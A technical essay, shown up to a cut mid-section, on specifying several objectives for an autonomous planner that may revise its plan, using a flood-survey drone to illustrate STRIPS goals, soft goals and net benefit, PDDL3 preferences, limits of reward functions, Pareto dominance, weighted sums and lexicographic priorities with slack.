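# Specifying Several Objectives for an Autonomous Planner That May Revise Its Plan

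## Plans, goals and the purposes behind them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can choose a course of action before it acts. A planner is a system that makes this choice using a description of its situation, its possible actions and its aims. Planners have helped schedule the daily activities of Mars rovers and have steered simulated rescue boats. A language-model agent that searches for flights on a website has much the same task.

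Most planners have more than one aim, and the aims compete for the same time, fuel or money. Conditions also usually change before the plan is finished. Whoever writes down the aims must therefore give the planner enough guidance to choose a good first plan and, when that plan fails, a good second one, perhaps at a moment when there is nobody to ask.

A planner's specification is everything it is told about what to bring about, avoid and trade off. The purpose is why the user wants the goals achieved, and the specification may state it only in part. The gap between the two rarely matters until the plan has to change.

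### What a planner takes in and gives back

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a program that plans for a robot moving among rooms and boxes. It is still the plainest case of planning, and it needs three inputs:

- The initial state is a list of facts that hold now, such as the robot being at place a and a box at place b.
- Each available action has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, in the form of one list of facts to delete and another of facts to add. To push a box from m to n, both robot and box must be at m. Afterwards the planner strikes out those two facts and writes in that both are at n.
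- The goal is a condition on the final state.

The output is a plan, in this case a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. In the notation of Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, if s is the set of facts true at some moment, then taking action a produces

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

which is the old facts, minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. Apply each action in turn, starting from the initial state I, and you get a final state. The sequence solves the task if that state contains every fact in the goal G. Where actions have costs, the cheapest solution is the optimal one.

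A goal of this kind is a thin sort of instruction. One of Fikes and Nilsson's tasks was to gather three boxes in one place, and the goal left the place open. STRIPS took the second and third boxes to where the first one stood, but any other meeting point would have passed the test. In another task the robot had to turn on a light switch mounted too high to reach. The plan was to go to a box, climb on to it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb on and turn on the light. Two of those six steps achieve nothing. The plan is a correct solution all the same, because the goal was a lit switch and nothing in the specification counted against wasted effort. (It was also a solution only inside the model: Fikes and Nilsson mention that the actual robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches.)

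Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research kept to this formulation for many years. Real missions do not fit it well. In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), David Smith, a NASA researcher, described how the Mars Exploration Rover teams chose their goals. During the first year of operations, scientists and engineers met every Martian night to choose the next day's activities. They wanted more than the rover had time, energy and data storage for. They valued some measurements above others, and nobody knew exactly how much charge a drive would use. Smith saw a deeper problem in that the scientists did not begin with a clear idea of their own goals, but worked out what they wanted by proposing options and looking at them. A goal given to a planner therefore reflects what its users had worked out by that point.

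### A survey after a flood

Suppose a drone is surveying a county after a flood. It must photograph five bridges, A to E, and return by 16:00 with at least 20% of its battery left. It should also fly low over a heron colony as little as possible. The county engineer needs the photographs to decide by 17:00 which road to reopen.

The engineer's decision is the purpose, and the rest is what a user would typically put into the specification. The return time and the battery reserve are hard goals, which every acceptable plan must meet. Sparing the herons is a soft goal, desirable but open to compromise. In STRIPS terms, the drone starts at its base with no pictures. Its two kinds of action are flying from one place to another and photographing a bridge, which has the precondition that the drone is at that bridge. (Plain STRIPS has no built-in way to represent time or battery charge, though later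 planning languages do.) One plan is to fly to A, B, C, D and E in turn and then home.

Soon after take-off, the wind picks up and leaves the drone with range for only three bridges. Then a road crew radios that C has collapsed.

Suppose the specification asks for pictures of as many bridges as possible within the limits, and the most the drone can now photograph is three of the five. If it can reach any three, all ten possible choices score the same, and six of them include C. If C is near the base or well away from the herons, a planner that breaks ties on battery use or on disturbance will favour it. The model doesn't rule this out, because a drone can still photograph a collapsed bridge. The planner has correctly followed the specification by returning three pictures, but the one of C is useless to an engineer who already knows that the road over C cannot reopen.

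Once the specification includes the engineer's decision, a picture is worth taking only if it could change which road the engineer reopens. No picture of bridge C could do that, so the planner skips C and chooses among the other four bridges.

Asking for as many *standing* bridges as possible would give the same result when a bridge has collapsed, but it wouldn't help if the road beyond D is under two metres of water or a helicopter crew has already photographed A. Each of those cases would need its own change to the goal, whereas a planner that works from the purpose can apply the same test to all of them. To do so, the planner needs some model of the decision, including which bridge carries which road and what the engineer has already heard. It will also be misled if the purpose is stated too narrowly. For example, if the county wants a picture of C for a repair estimate, it would be wrong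 to skip C.

People who work under orders face the same problem. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) examines settings where a distant supervisor sends plans and procedures to people on the spot. The plans often fit unforeseen local situations badly, so those people have to adapt them based on their understanding of the supervisor's intent. They can draw on training and shared experience to understand that intent, while a STRIPS-style planner has only what someone wrote into it.

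### Changing the plan and changing the goal

Plan revision changes the remaining steps but keeps the specification the same, while goal revision changes the specification itself by dropping, relaxing, adding or replacing an aim. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (2022) contrasts classical planning, which looks for a way to reach a fixed goal, with goal reasoning, in which an agent may suspend a goal, change its priority or abandon it.

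Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, built an agent that can revise both its plans and its goals. It controls a simulated boat that picks up tsunami survivors, and waves can wash those survivors overboard. When an event upsets the current plan, the design allows the agent to revise the plan by repairing it or looking for another with the same goal. The agent can also revise the goal by deferring it, formulating a different one or dropping it. If the boat reaches base with fewer people than expected, the agent adopts a new goal of returning to the last area it surveyed to look for the missing people.

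Each goal in this system has two tests, one for whether it has already come true and one for whether it has become unachievable, and the agent drops the goal if either test succeeds. Neither test would help with the picture of C, because the drone has not taken the picture and nothing prevents it from doing so. The engineer already knows the state of C, but that condition is one level above the goal, so neither test checks it. Rizzo and colleagues do derive their goals from higher-level objectives, which is the right place to test for such a condition, but somebody still has to write the test. The boat, for example, goes back for the people it lost because its designers foresaw that people might fall off.

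Pozanco and colleagues give a case where goal revision looks harder to judge. A truck with two packages to deliver burns more fuel than expected. It could deliver only one of them, or it could unload both at an intermediate stop, which they call a reasonable compromise. Whether that compromise is reasonable depends on why the packages were needed. If the recipients can walk to the stop, little is lost. If one package holds vaccine that must go into a refrigerator at its destination, delivering that package is better than leaving both at the stop.

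The user can also revise the goal. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, covers the case where someone asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles and may change the request while the agent is still working.

Whether a change is plan revision or goal revision depends on what the user wrote down. If the drone's specification lists five pictures as hard goals, the wind has made it unsolvable, and flying to three bridges requires goal revision. If the goal is to take as many pictures as possible, the same flight is plan revision. If the goal is to take the pictures that could change the engineer's decision, leaving out C is also plan revision. The drone might fly the same route in all three cases, but only in the first does someone have to change the instructions beforehand. This is a large part of the case for writing the purpose down, because the planner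 can then adapt further without changing what the user asked for.

### Why nobody writes the whole plan in advance

In principle, a planner can avoid revision altogether if its plan is a complete policy rather than a sequence of actions. *Cognitive Robotics* (Matteucci, 2018) describes a policy as a direct mapping from states to actions. A complete policy specifies an action for every state, so the drone would look up what to do about the wind.

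However, the number of states grows quickly. Each of the five bridges may be standing or down, which gives 32 combinations. Depending on the wind, the drone may have enough range for anywhere from zero to five bridges, which raises the number to 192. The drone may also have taken any subset of the five pictures and may be at any bridge or at its base, so the total is 36,864, even though the model does not yet include time or the heron. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the total. A computer can handle tens of thousands of states, but Smith notes that the search quickly becomes intractable when several actions run at once and each takes an uncertain amount of time.

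A policy is limited by its model as well as by computing power, because it covers only the states that the model can describe. In *STRIPS*, a technical note on the unfinished program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) adopted the convention of listing what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays as it was. This convention is sensible and saves a great deal of work, but it leaves out wind, which no action of the drone's causes, unless someone adds it to the model. Rizzo and colleagues make the point about goals as well as actions. It may be impossible or infeasible to say beforehand which goal an agent should pursue in every contingency when it sees only part of its surroundings, its actions have uncertain results, or others are changing things too.

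Smith recommends a more modest approach to uncertain timing, using simple, partial policies that leave slack in important places and keep the plan out of dead ends. One such policy for the drone would be to turn for home once the battery holds just enough for the return flight plus the 20% reserve. This rule covers one foreseeable danger, and the planner can handle others by revising the plan.

### What a specification needs if it is to guide revision

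After the wind and the collapse, four possible sets of three bridges remain: A, B and D; A, B and E; A, D and E; and B, D and E. Working through the choice among them shows what the specification has to contain.

- It needs the aims, and among them the decision that the pictures are for. Without that, C is still in the running.
- It needs their relative importance. Suppose a picture of A would help the engineer most but takes the drone low over the herons. The purpose rules out C, but it cannot settle how much disturbance a picture of A is worth. Someone has to have said.
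- It needs the reasons for steps. Suppose the first plan has the drone climb before it reaches B. If the climb is there to clear a power line, it must stay in any new route that passes the line. If it was there to get a long view of C, it can go. Limits have reasons too. The 16:00 return may give the engineer an hour with the pictures, or it may clear the airspace for rescue helicopters. A drone that could radio its pictures back might land late without much harm in the first case, and would be a hazard in the second.
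- It needs to state what the planner may change without asking. Changing the order of the bridges is surely fine and landing in another county surely is not, but dropping a bridge could go either way. Smith's rover scientists wanted to give instructions of this sort, for instance to keep three particular activities but finish one of them before 4 p.m.
- It needs to state what must never happen. A fourth picture would help the engineer, and the battery reserve is enough to get it. A planner that weighed everything by its service to the purpose could well decide to spend that reserve, so the 20% has to hold however useful the extra picture would be.

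## Writing down the aims

If all five pictures are hard goals, the wind makes the drone's task unsolvable, and a STRIPS-style planner reports failure. It doesn't return a plan for the best three pictures, because under these goals three pictures are no better than none.

### What an all-or-nothing goal leaves out

A goal stated as a condition divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) objects that this gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that all reach the goal, and no guidance when no plan does. Its example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get good or bad bananas, quickly or slowly, and may slip on a peel along the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse for it than some without.

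Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, made the objection precise for uncertain worlds. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The plan most likely to achieve the goal is guaranteed to have the highest expected utility only if utility has just two values, a high one wherever the goal holds at the end and a low one everywhere else. This form doesn't fit the preferences of someone who would take two library books if the third is on loan, or who cares how much fuel an errand uses. Planning researchers mostly used it anyway. Haddawy and Hanks counted 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms at three conferences between 1992 and 1996, and 55 of them defined success this way.

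Wellman and Doyle's repair was to read a goal as a preference with other things equal. Write an outcome as a pair, with γ or ¬γ for whether the goal holds and β for everything else about the outcome. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β) for every β

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". A picture of A is a goal in this sense if having it is never worse than lacking it, given the same battery level, the same disturbance to the herons and the same other pictures. It doesn't follow that the drone should fly to A, since the flight changes the battery level and the disturbance too.

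If goals are read as preferences that apply only when nothing else differs, they can be used to rank very few plans. Photographing A, B and D is better than photographing only B and D, all else being equal. It can't be compared with photographing B, D and E, because each plan yields a picture that the other lacks. Wellman and Doyle concluded that someone has to specify how strongly the user prefers one goal to another.

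They also found that whether something counts as a goal can depend on how one describes the outcomes. People prefer to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefer not to otherwise, so neither wearing one nor going without is a goal. But if one describes the outcomes so that whether people wear a raincoat can vary only when it rains, wearing one becomes a goal. One of their remedies is to state the more fundamental aim of staying dry. Similarly, the engineer wants a picture of bridge C only while the state of C is unknown.

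### Soft goals and net benefit

Telescope and rover planners routinely face more goals than they have time for. In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, Smith (2004) described the general problem of choosing, from many goals of differing value, a subset that fits the available time and resources. The obvious method is to go down the list in order of importance and keep whatever still fits. This works reasonably well when the resources needed for one goal don't depend on the others, but for a rover they do. In Smith's small example, the rover has eight units of energy. Imaging either of two rocks alone uses five units, but imaging both uses exactly eight, because the rocks are close together and the rover makes the long drive only once. A planner that added the separate figures would wrongly conclude that only one image fits.

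Smith's planner seeks the most value within a fixed budget. Another version puts a price on the resources as well, and van den Briel and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, termed it net benefit. The utility of a plan π is the value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

u(π) = Σ u(p) over the soft goals p that π achieves − c(π)

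Maximizing net benefit requires deciding how much fuel a picture is worth, but setting a budget does not. The drone could use both methods, with a budget for time and battery and a penalty for disturbing the herons.

Suppose the county values a picture of bridge A at 40 points, B at 25, D at 30 and E at 20, and subtracts two points for every minute of low flight over the colony. Reaching A takes eight such minutes, and reaching the other bridges takes none. C is excluded because the engineer already knows it has collapsed.

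| Bridges photographed | Value of pictures | Heron charge | Net benefit | Value missed plus heron charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 95 | 16 | 79 | 36 |
| A, B, E | 85 | 16 | 69 | 46 |
| A, D, E | 90 | 16 | 74 | 41 |
| B, D, E | 75 | 0 | 75 | 40 |

The planner should choose A, B and D. If the wind then closes that route, the planner can take the next option, B, D and E, without asking anyone.

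Adding up values assumes that each picture is worth the same whichever others the engineer gets. If one road crosses both B and D, neither picture alone can show that the road is open, and the sum is wrong. Haddawy and Hanks discuss a truck that must be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing only one is of little use. They treat the pair as a single goal with two parts. In their view, two goals that are merely hard to achieve together, such as having a clean truck and having it at a depot at the end of a muddy road, can still have independent values, and the difficulty belongs in the model of the world. They also allow a goal to be partly met, so that three tons of rock can be worth more than two while anything under two is worthless.

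### Turning soft goals back into hard ones

A planner needs no special machinery for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed how to rewrite the task so that a planner which only looks for the cheapest way to reach hard goals finds the plan with the highest net benefit. The rewriting has four steps:

1. Give every original action an extra precondition, that the task is in "normal mode". This is true at the start.
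2. Add a free action called *end*, which switches normal mode off and "end mode" on. No action switches it back, so the flying and photographing are over.
3. For each soft goal p, add a new hard goal p′, which the planner can achieve in end mode in either of two ways. The action *collect(p)* costs nothing but requires p to be true. The action *forgo(p)* requires p to be false and costs u(p), the value of the goal.
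4. Make both actions use up the same precondition, which nothing restores. The plan then contains exactly one of them for each soft goal.

For A, B and D, the rewritten plan is the original flight followed by *end*, *collect(A)*, *collect(B)*, *collect(D)* and *forgo(E)*. It costs 16 points for the herons and 20 for giving up E, which makes 36. In general, if π′ is the rewritten version of plan π,

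c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over the goals missed = Σ u(p) over all soft goals − u(π)

The sum over all soft goals is the same for every plan (115 here), so the plan with the lowest rewritten cost has the highest net benefit. The last two columns of the table rank the four plans identically.

Keyder and Geffner tested this on problems from planning competitions. A version of the planner HSP that only minimises cost solved 78 of 180 rewritten problems, while the winner of the 2008 competition's net-benefit track solved 71 of the originals. In a second test, on planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, the cost-only planner LAMA found the best plan in all but 12 or 13 of 110 problems. The best planner with built-in soft goals did so in 34. An earlier comparison had favoured planners with built-in soft goals. Keyder and Geffner attributed this to a poor cost estimate, which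 led the cost-only planner to forgo every soft goal, and to the many equivalent orders in which it could collect and forgo the goals. They addressed the second problem by imposing a single order. These planners date from 2008, so the scores are weak evidence about the best method today, but the proof that the rewritten problems are equivalent to the originals still holds.

### Conditions on the whole course of action

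The goals so far concern the final state, but the herons are disturbed on the way. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the standard language of planning competitions, PDDL, with conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Four of the operators cover most needs:

- `(always p)` requires p to hold in every state.
- `(sometime p)` requires p to hold in at least one state.
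- `(at-most-once p)` allows p to hold during one unbroken stretch at most. A drone that stays over the colony for ten minutes satisfies it, and one that leaves and comes back doesn't.
- `(within t p)` requires p to hold at some moment no later than t. Plain STRIPS has no clock, so there t counts the moments at which actions happen.

Any of these can be a hard constraint. Labelling it a `preference` makes it soft, and a metric then sets the penalty for violating it. Here is the flood survey, with time in minutes from a 13:00 take-off:

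```
(:goal (and
   (>= (battery) 20)
   (preference picA (or (settled A) (photographed A)))
   (preference picB (or (settled B) (photographed B)))
   (preference picC (or (settled C) (photographed C)))
   (preference picD (or (settled D) (photographed D)))
   (preference picE (or (settled E) (photographed E)))))

(:constraints (and
   (within 180 (landed))
   (preference one-pass (at-most-once (low-over-colony)))))

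(:metric minimize
   (+ (* 40 (is-violated picA)) (* 25 (is-violated picB))
      (* 35 (is-violated picC)) (* 30 (is-violated picD))
      (* 20 (is-violated picE)) (* 10 (is-violated one-pass))
      (* 2 (minutes-low-over-colony))))
```

The fact `(settled C)` means that the engineer already knows enough about C. When the road crew's report arrives, someone adds that fact to the state, and every plan then satisfies the preference for C, even without a picture of C. Similarly, someone can add `(settled A)` if a helicopter crew has already photographed A. These facts are a simple substitute for a full model of the engineer's decision, and using them follows Wellman and Doyle's advice to state the more fundamental aim.

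`(landed)` stands for a fact that only the final landing at base makes true. Using `(within 180 (at drone base))` instead would not work. The drone is at base at minute 0, so every plan satisfies that condition, including one in which the drone never returns.

Two plans both keep the hard limits. The first photographs A, B and D and crosses the colony once, for eight minutes. Missing E adds 20 and the heron minutes add 16, so it scores 36. The second photographs B, D and E, avoids the colony, and scores 40 for missing A. Lower scores are better, so the first plan wins. (These figures match the last column of the table because a violation adds the same penalty as the corresponding *forgo* action.) If the drone instead had to cross the colony both on the way to A and on the way back, for four minutes each time, the heron minutes would be unchanged, but the first plan would violate `one-pass`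 and score 46, so the second plan would be better.

The position of a quantifier also matters. A single preference covering all five bridges adds one penalty whether the planner misses one picture or all five, while a separate preference for each bridge adds a penalty for every missed picture. PDDL3.0 also doesn't measure how badly a preference is violated, which is why the fragment counts heron minutes separately. The weights are invented, and the next section covers how to choose real ones. Planning.wiki, an online reference for the language, rates support for the constraints as medium and usage as low, so anyone who wants to use them should first check that their planner accepts them.

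### Temporal logic and graded alternatives

The PDDL3 operators are a restricted form of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. LTL also has *next* and *until*, and it allows nested operators, which PDDL3.0 doesn't. For example, "Whenever the battery falls below 30%, head for home and keep heading there until landed" needs an *until* inside an *always*. Gerevini and Long left out such nesting to keep the language manageable for competitors.

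Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, built a preference language on LTL. Because plans are finite, they define the operators over finite sequences, so *always* means at every point up to the end of the plan. Their conditions can nest and can refer to actions as well as states. They argue that, with a finite set of facts, these additions don't move planning into a harder complexity class than plain STRIPS, and that checking whether a plan satisfies a condition takes polynomial time.

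Their language also has graded alternatives, each with a number from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). A plan gets the number of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none. In their example, Claire is tired and wants dinner. For food, she gives spaghetti 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For convenience, she gives takeaway 0, cooking without leaving the house 0.2, a restaurant 0.7 and cooking after a shopping trip 0.9. If food comes strictly first and convenience only breaks ties, her best option is spaghetti at a restaurant. If she adds the two numbers, takeaway pizza is best, with a total of 0.4 compared with 0.7 for spaghetti at a restaurant. For the drone, the alternatives might be a close-up of the bridge deck at 0 and a distant view at 0.4, so the planner has a fallback when wind makes close-ups impossible.

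### What a reward function cannot express

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer usually writes the aims as a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The agent maximises the expected total reward over time, with later rewards usually discounted. The reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed this way.

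A reward that depends only on the current state and action, as rewards usually do, can't always express the aim. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines when such a reward can separate a set of acceptable policies from all the rest.

The drone photographs B and then D, and at each it can use its colour camera or its infrared camera. The engineer wants to compare the two pictures. Either camera will do, provided it is the same one both times. The state records only where the drone is. Let b₁ and b₂ be the rewards for colour and infrared at B, and d₁ and d₂ the rewards at D, with any discount already applied. The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to

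(b₁ + d₁) + (b₂ + d₂)

and those for the two unacceptable ones, which mix the cameras, add up to

(b₁ + d₂) + (b₂ + d₁)

Both sums add the same four numbers, so they are equal. No choice of rewards can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then have to be larger than the second.

If the task changes so that infrared drains the battery, and only using it twice is unacceptable, rewarding infrared less than colour at both places ranks that policy last. But it also ranks using colour twice above the two mixed policies, although the engineer has no such preference. Any reward that made the three acceptable policies equally good would make the fourth equally good too. Abel and colleagues use a two-state case with this structure to distinguish a reward that makes all acceptable policies optimal from one that only ranks them above the rest.

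Recording in the state which camera was used at B solves the matching problem, because the planner can then earn its reward at D for a match. The tasks a reward can express therefore depend on what the state records. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any reward, and gave efficient algorithms that construct a reward for a given task or establish that none exists. Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate this result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as holding in every finite environment. That is too strong, since an environment with only one possible policy is a trivial exception.

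Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a user's preferences must be like for a reward to represent them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists the five conditions:

- Completeness: the user can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if the user prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
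- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, doesn't reverse it.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: roughly, putting the same step in front of two futures scales the strength of preference between them by a discount γ and does nothing else.

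Someone with several aims can easily break these. A user who can't say whether a picture of A is worth disturbing the herons has incomplete preferences, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward rules out aims that are incomparable or incommensurable. The battery reserve can break continuity. Suppose the county prefers four pictures to three, but would take three with the reserve intact over any gamble that risks the reserve for a fourth. Continuity requires some chance of success high enough to make the gamble equally good, and the county recognises none. A very large penalty for breaking the reserve only approximates this view. Taken strictly, it needs a hard limit alongside the reward. (No real flight is free of risk, so in practice the county would have to say how small a risk it accepts.)

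### Choosing a form for plans that will change

Hard goals suit limits such as the battery reserve, because the planner can check every revised plan against them. They are a poor choice for anything the user might give up, because somebody has to change the specification to drop one.

Soft goals with stated values avoid that. The planner can solve the same problem again from wherever the drone now is, and pictures already taken still count. Heron charges already incurred are the same however the drone continues, so they don't affect the choice of plan. Keyder and Geffner's rewriting also helps here, because the plan lists each aim it gives up and the value lost. If the wind drops, *forgo(E)* in the plan shows that the drone could go back for E.

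Temporal conditions carry over to a new route because they restrict the states a plan passes through without fixing its steps. But they depend on what has already happened. If the planner restarts at minute 90 with `(within 180 (landed))` unchanged, the drone would have until 17:30 to land, and `at-most-once` would allow a second pass over the colony. Someone has to update such conditions during the flight, and a later section explains how.

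A reward function gives the planner a value for every state in the model, which helps when chance plays a large part and the planner has to weigh many possible outcomes. But it is harder to amend. As Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. If the specification contains only "40 for a picture of A", nobody can tell from the number whether it still applies after the helicopter crew has sent its own picture. With the preference in the PDDL3 fragment, adding `(settled A)` is enough, so the drone can leave the herons alone.

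## Setting the trade-offs

The flood-survey specification penalizes the drone two points, an invented figure, for every minute it flies low over the herons. A real county would have to set its own penalty, but a planner can discard some plans before the county does so.

### Dominance

Write f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) for the scores of plan x on n criteria, arranged so that higher is better. Plan x dominates plan y if

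fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one j

A plan is undominated if no other available plan dominates it. (Much of the literature says "Pareto optimal", and calls the set of such plans the Pareto front.)

The survey has two criteria, the value of the pictures and the minutes of low flight. Of the four plans in the earlier table, the three that include A all spend eight minutes over the colony, so A, B, D, which has the best pictures at 95 points, dominates the other two. B, D, E is worth only 75 points but avoids the colony, so A, B, D does not dominate it. The county therefore has to decide whether 20 more points of picture value justify eight minutes of disturbance. They do if the county considers avoiding a minute of disturbance to be worth less than 2.5 points. The county only needs to know whether that value is above or below 2.5.

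The planner must recompute the undominated set whenever the options change. If wind closes the route through A, B and D, then A, D, E is no longer dominated. Its pictures are worth 15 points more than those of B, D, E, so the break-even rate drops to 15/8, or about 1.9 points a minute. A planner that had stored only the two undominated plans would have discarded A, D, E.

The user has to add a way to choose among undominated plans, usually a weighted sum, a strict order of priority, limits on some criteria, or a non-linear utility.

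### Weighted sums

The planner picks the plan with the highest value of

w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

where each weight wᵢ is positive. Net benefit, from the previous section, is a sum of this kind. It is easy to compute, and it works well in many cases, but some undominated plans are out of its reach.

Suppose a second drone has to map the flooded area. The county scores each of the drone's plans from 0 to 1 on coverage (the share of the area the drone photographs) and quiet (the share of heron nests it leaves undisturbed). Coverage has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w.

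| Plan | Coverage | Quiet | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 1.0 | 0 | w |
| Partial survey | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 1.0 | 1 − w |

The partial survey is undominated, because each of the other plans does worse than it on one criterion. But no pair of weights selects it. It always scores 0.45, while the other plans score w and 1 − w, one of which is always at least 0.5. If a county that wanted a compromise raised w from 0.49 to 0.51, the drone would switch from staying at base to disturbing every nest.

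On a graph of coverage against quiet, the partial survey lies below the straight line joining the other two plans, so no weights favour it. More generally, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough*, no weights favour the plans in any part of the undominated set that curves inward.

If the drone flies every day, alternating between the full survey and staying at base gets round this, averaging 0.5 on both criteria rather than 0.45. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) mention such mixtures in *It's a matter of timescale* as a way of filling the gaps. For a single flight, though, tossing a coin between the two gives the county either no coverage or no quiet, and it wanted some of each.

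### What a weight depends on

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose picture points and low-flight minutes each have a weight of 0.5. The plan A, B, D then scores 47.5 − 4 = 43.5 and B, D, E scores 37.5, so the drone crosses the colony. If the planner records the same eight minutes as 480 seconds and keeps the same weights, A, B, D scores 47.5 − 240 = −192.5 and the drone stays away.

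A common remedy is to rescale every criterion to run from 0 to 1. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, did this for an interface on which a user mixes "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" like paints to choose a robot's path. For each criterion they computed

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the lowest and highest come from the undominated paths. This gets rid of the units, but it makes the meaning of a weight depend on which plans happen to be available.

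That matters when a plan drops out. In the bridge survey, suppose the rescaled objectives have weights of 0.55 for pictures and 0.45 for avoiding the colony. A, B, D has the best pictures and the most disturbance, so it scores 0.55, and B, D, E scores 0.45. The planner chooses A, B, D, as it would at a fixed rate of two points a minute. If the wind then closes that route, the undominated plans are A, D, E and B, D, E. After rescaling, they again score 0.55 and 0.45, so the drone flies over the colony to photograph A. At the fixed rate, the planner would have chosen B, D, E, by 75 to 74. The weights did not change, but the rescaling cut the implied rate from about 2.0 points a minute to about 1.5.

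Fixing the ranges in advance avoids this. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds a bonus for finding relevant material to a score for the final answer. Both lie between 0 and 1 by definition, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one. When two answers are closer in quality, the bonus can put the worse one ahead. An answer scoring 0.6 with the full bonus gets 0.85, while an answer scoring 0.8 with no bonus stays at 0.8. The researchers checked for such reversals on 2,617 pairs of saved runs before settling on the weight, which is sensible for any weight.

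### Strict priorities and slack

Some users would rather rank their criteria than price them. Under a strict (or "lexicographic") priority order, plan x beats plan y if, for some k,

f₁(x) = f₁(y), …, fₖ₋₁(x) = fₖ₋₁(y), and fₖ(x) > fₖ(y)

so a lower criterion counts only when the plans tie on everything above it. A planner can apply this by elimination. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) describes removing every choice that falls short on the first objective and then optimising the second over whatever remains. One of its cases is to reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, as quickly as possible.

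The trouble is that the first criterion can override the second for almost nothing. Say the mapping drone has three routes:

| Route | Coverage | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| Centre | 0.895 | 0.60 |
| South | 0.887 | 0.90 |

If coverage comes first, the drone flies north, which gains half a percentage point of coverage over the centre route but disturbs half the nests in the colony. Strict priority orders typically produce results like this. Wray and Zilberstein (2015) point out in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that exact ties are very unlikely in practice, so the planner often ignores every criterion after the first.

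Their repair is slack, a small loss that the user will accept on a higher criterion for the sake of a lower one. With slack δ on the first criterion, the planner keeps the plans

X₁ = {x : best available f₁ − f₁(x) ≤ δ}

and picks the one with the highest f₂. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the step down a list of any length, with a separate tolerance at each level. With δ = 0.01, the north and centre routes survive, and the drone takes the centre one. South misses the cut by 0.003.

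When a plan consists of many decisions, small losses add up. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, worked out how much to allow at each one. If every decision may lose up to η, and γ is the discount on later steps, the total loss is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

so setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the total within δ. With a total slack of ten seconds and γ = 0.9, each decision may cost one second.

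They tried this on real road maps of ten cities, for a simulated car that can drive itself only on main roads. The planner puts travel time first when the driver is alert, with ten seconds' slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself, and puts reducing the strain of manual driving first when the driver is tired. They also proved that some policies of this kind cannot be reproduced by any single set of weights, because different states call for different weights. The method took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long to compute as a weighted sum on the same processor, so speed is a weak reason to prefer weights. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) also lets the order of priority depend on context.

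Because the planner measures slack from the best available plan, losing a plan it wasn't going to use can change its choice. Suppose the drone is about to take the centre route when the north route closes. The best available coverage is now 0.895, which brings the south route within 0.01 of the best, so the drone switches to the south. If routes keep closing, coverage can slip a little further each time, even though every step stays within the permitted slack.

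A fixed threshold stays the same when a route opens or closes. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each criterion except the last has a level beyond which improvement brings no benefit. If the county sets that level at 0.88 for coverage, the three routes tie and the drone takes the south one, whether or not the north route is open.

### Limits on some criteria

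The user can also set minimum levels for all criteria but one, and have the planner do as well as possible on that one:

maximise f₁(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≥ cᵢ for i = 2, …, n

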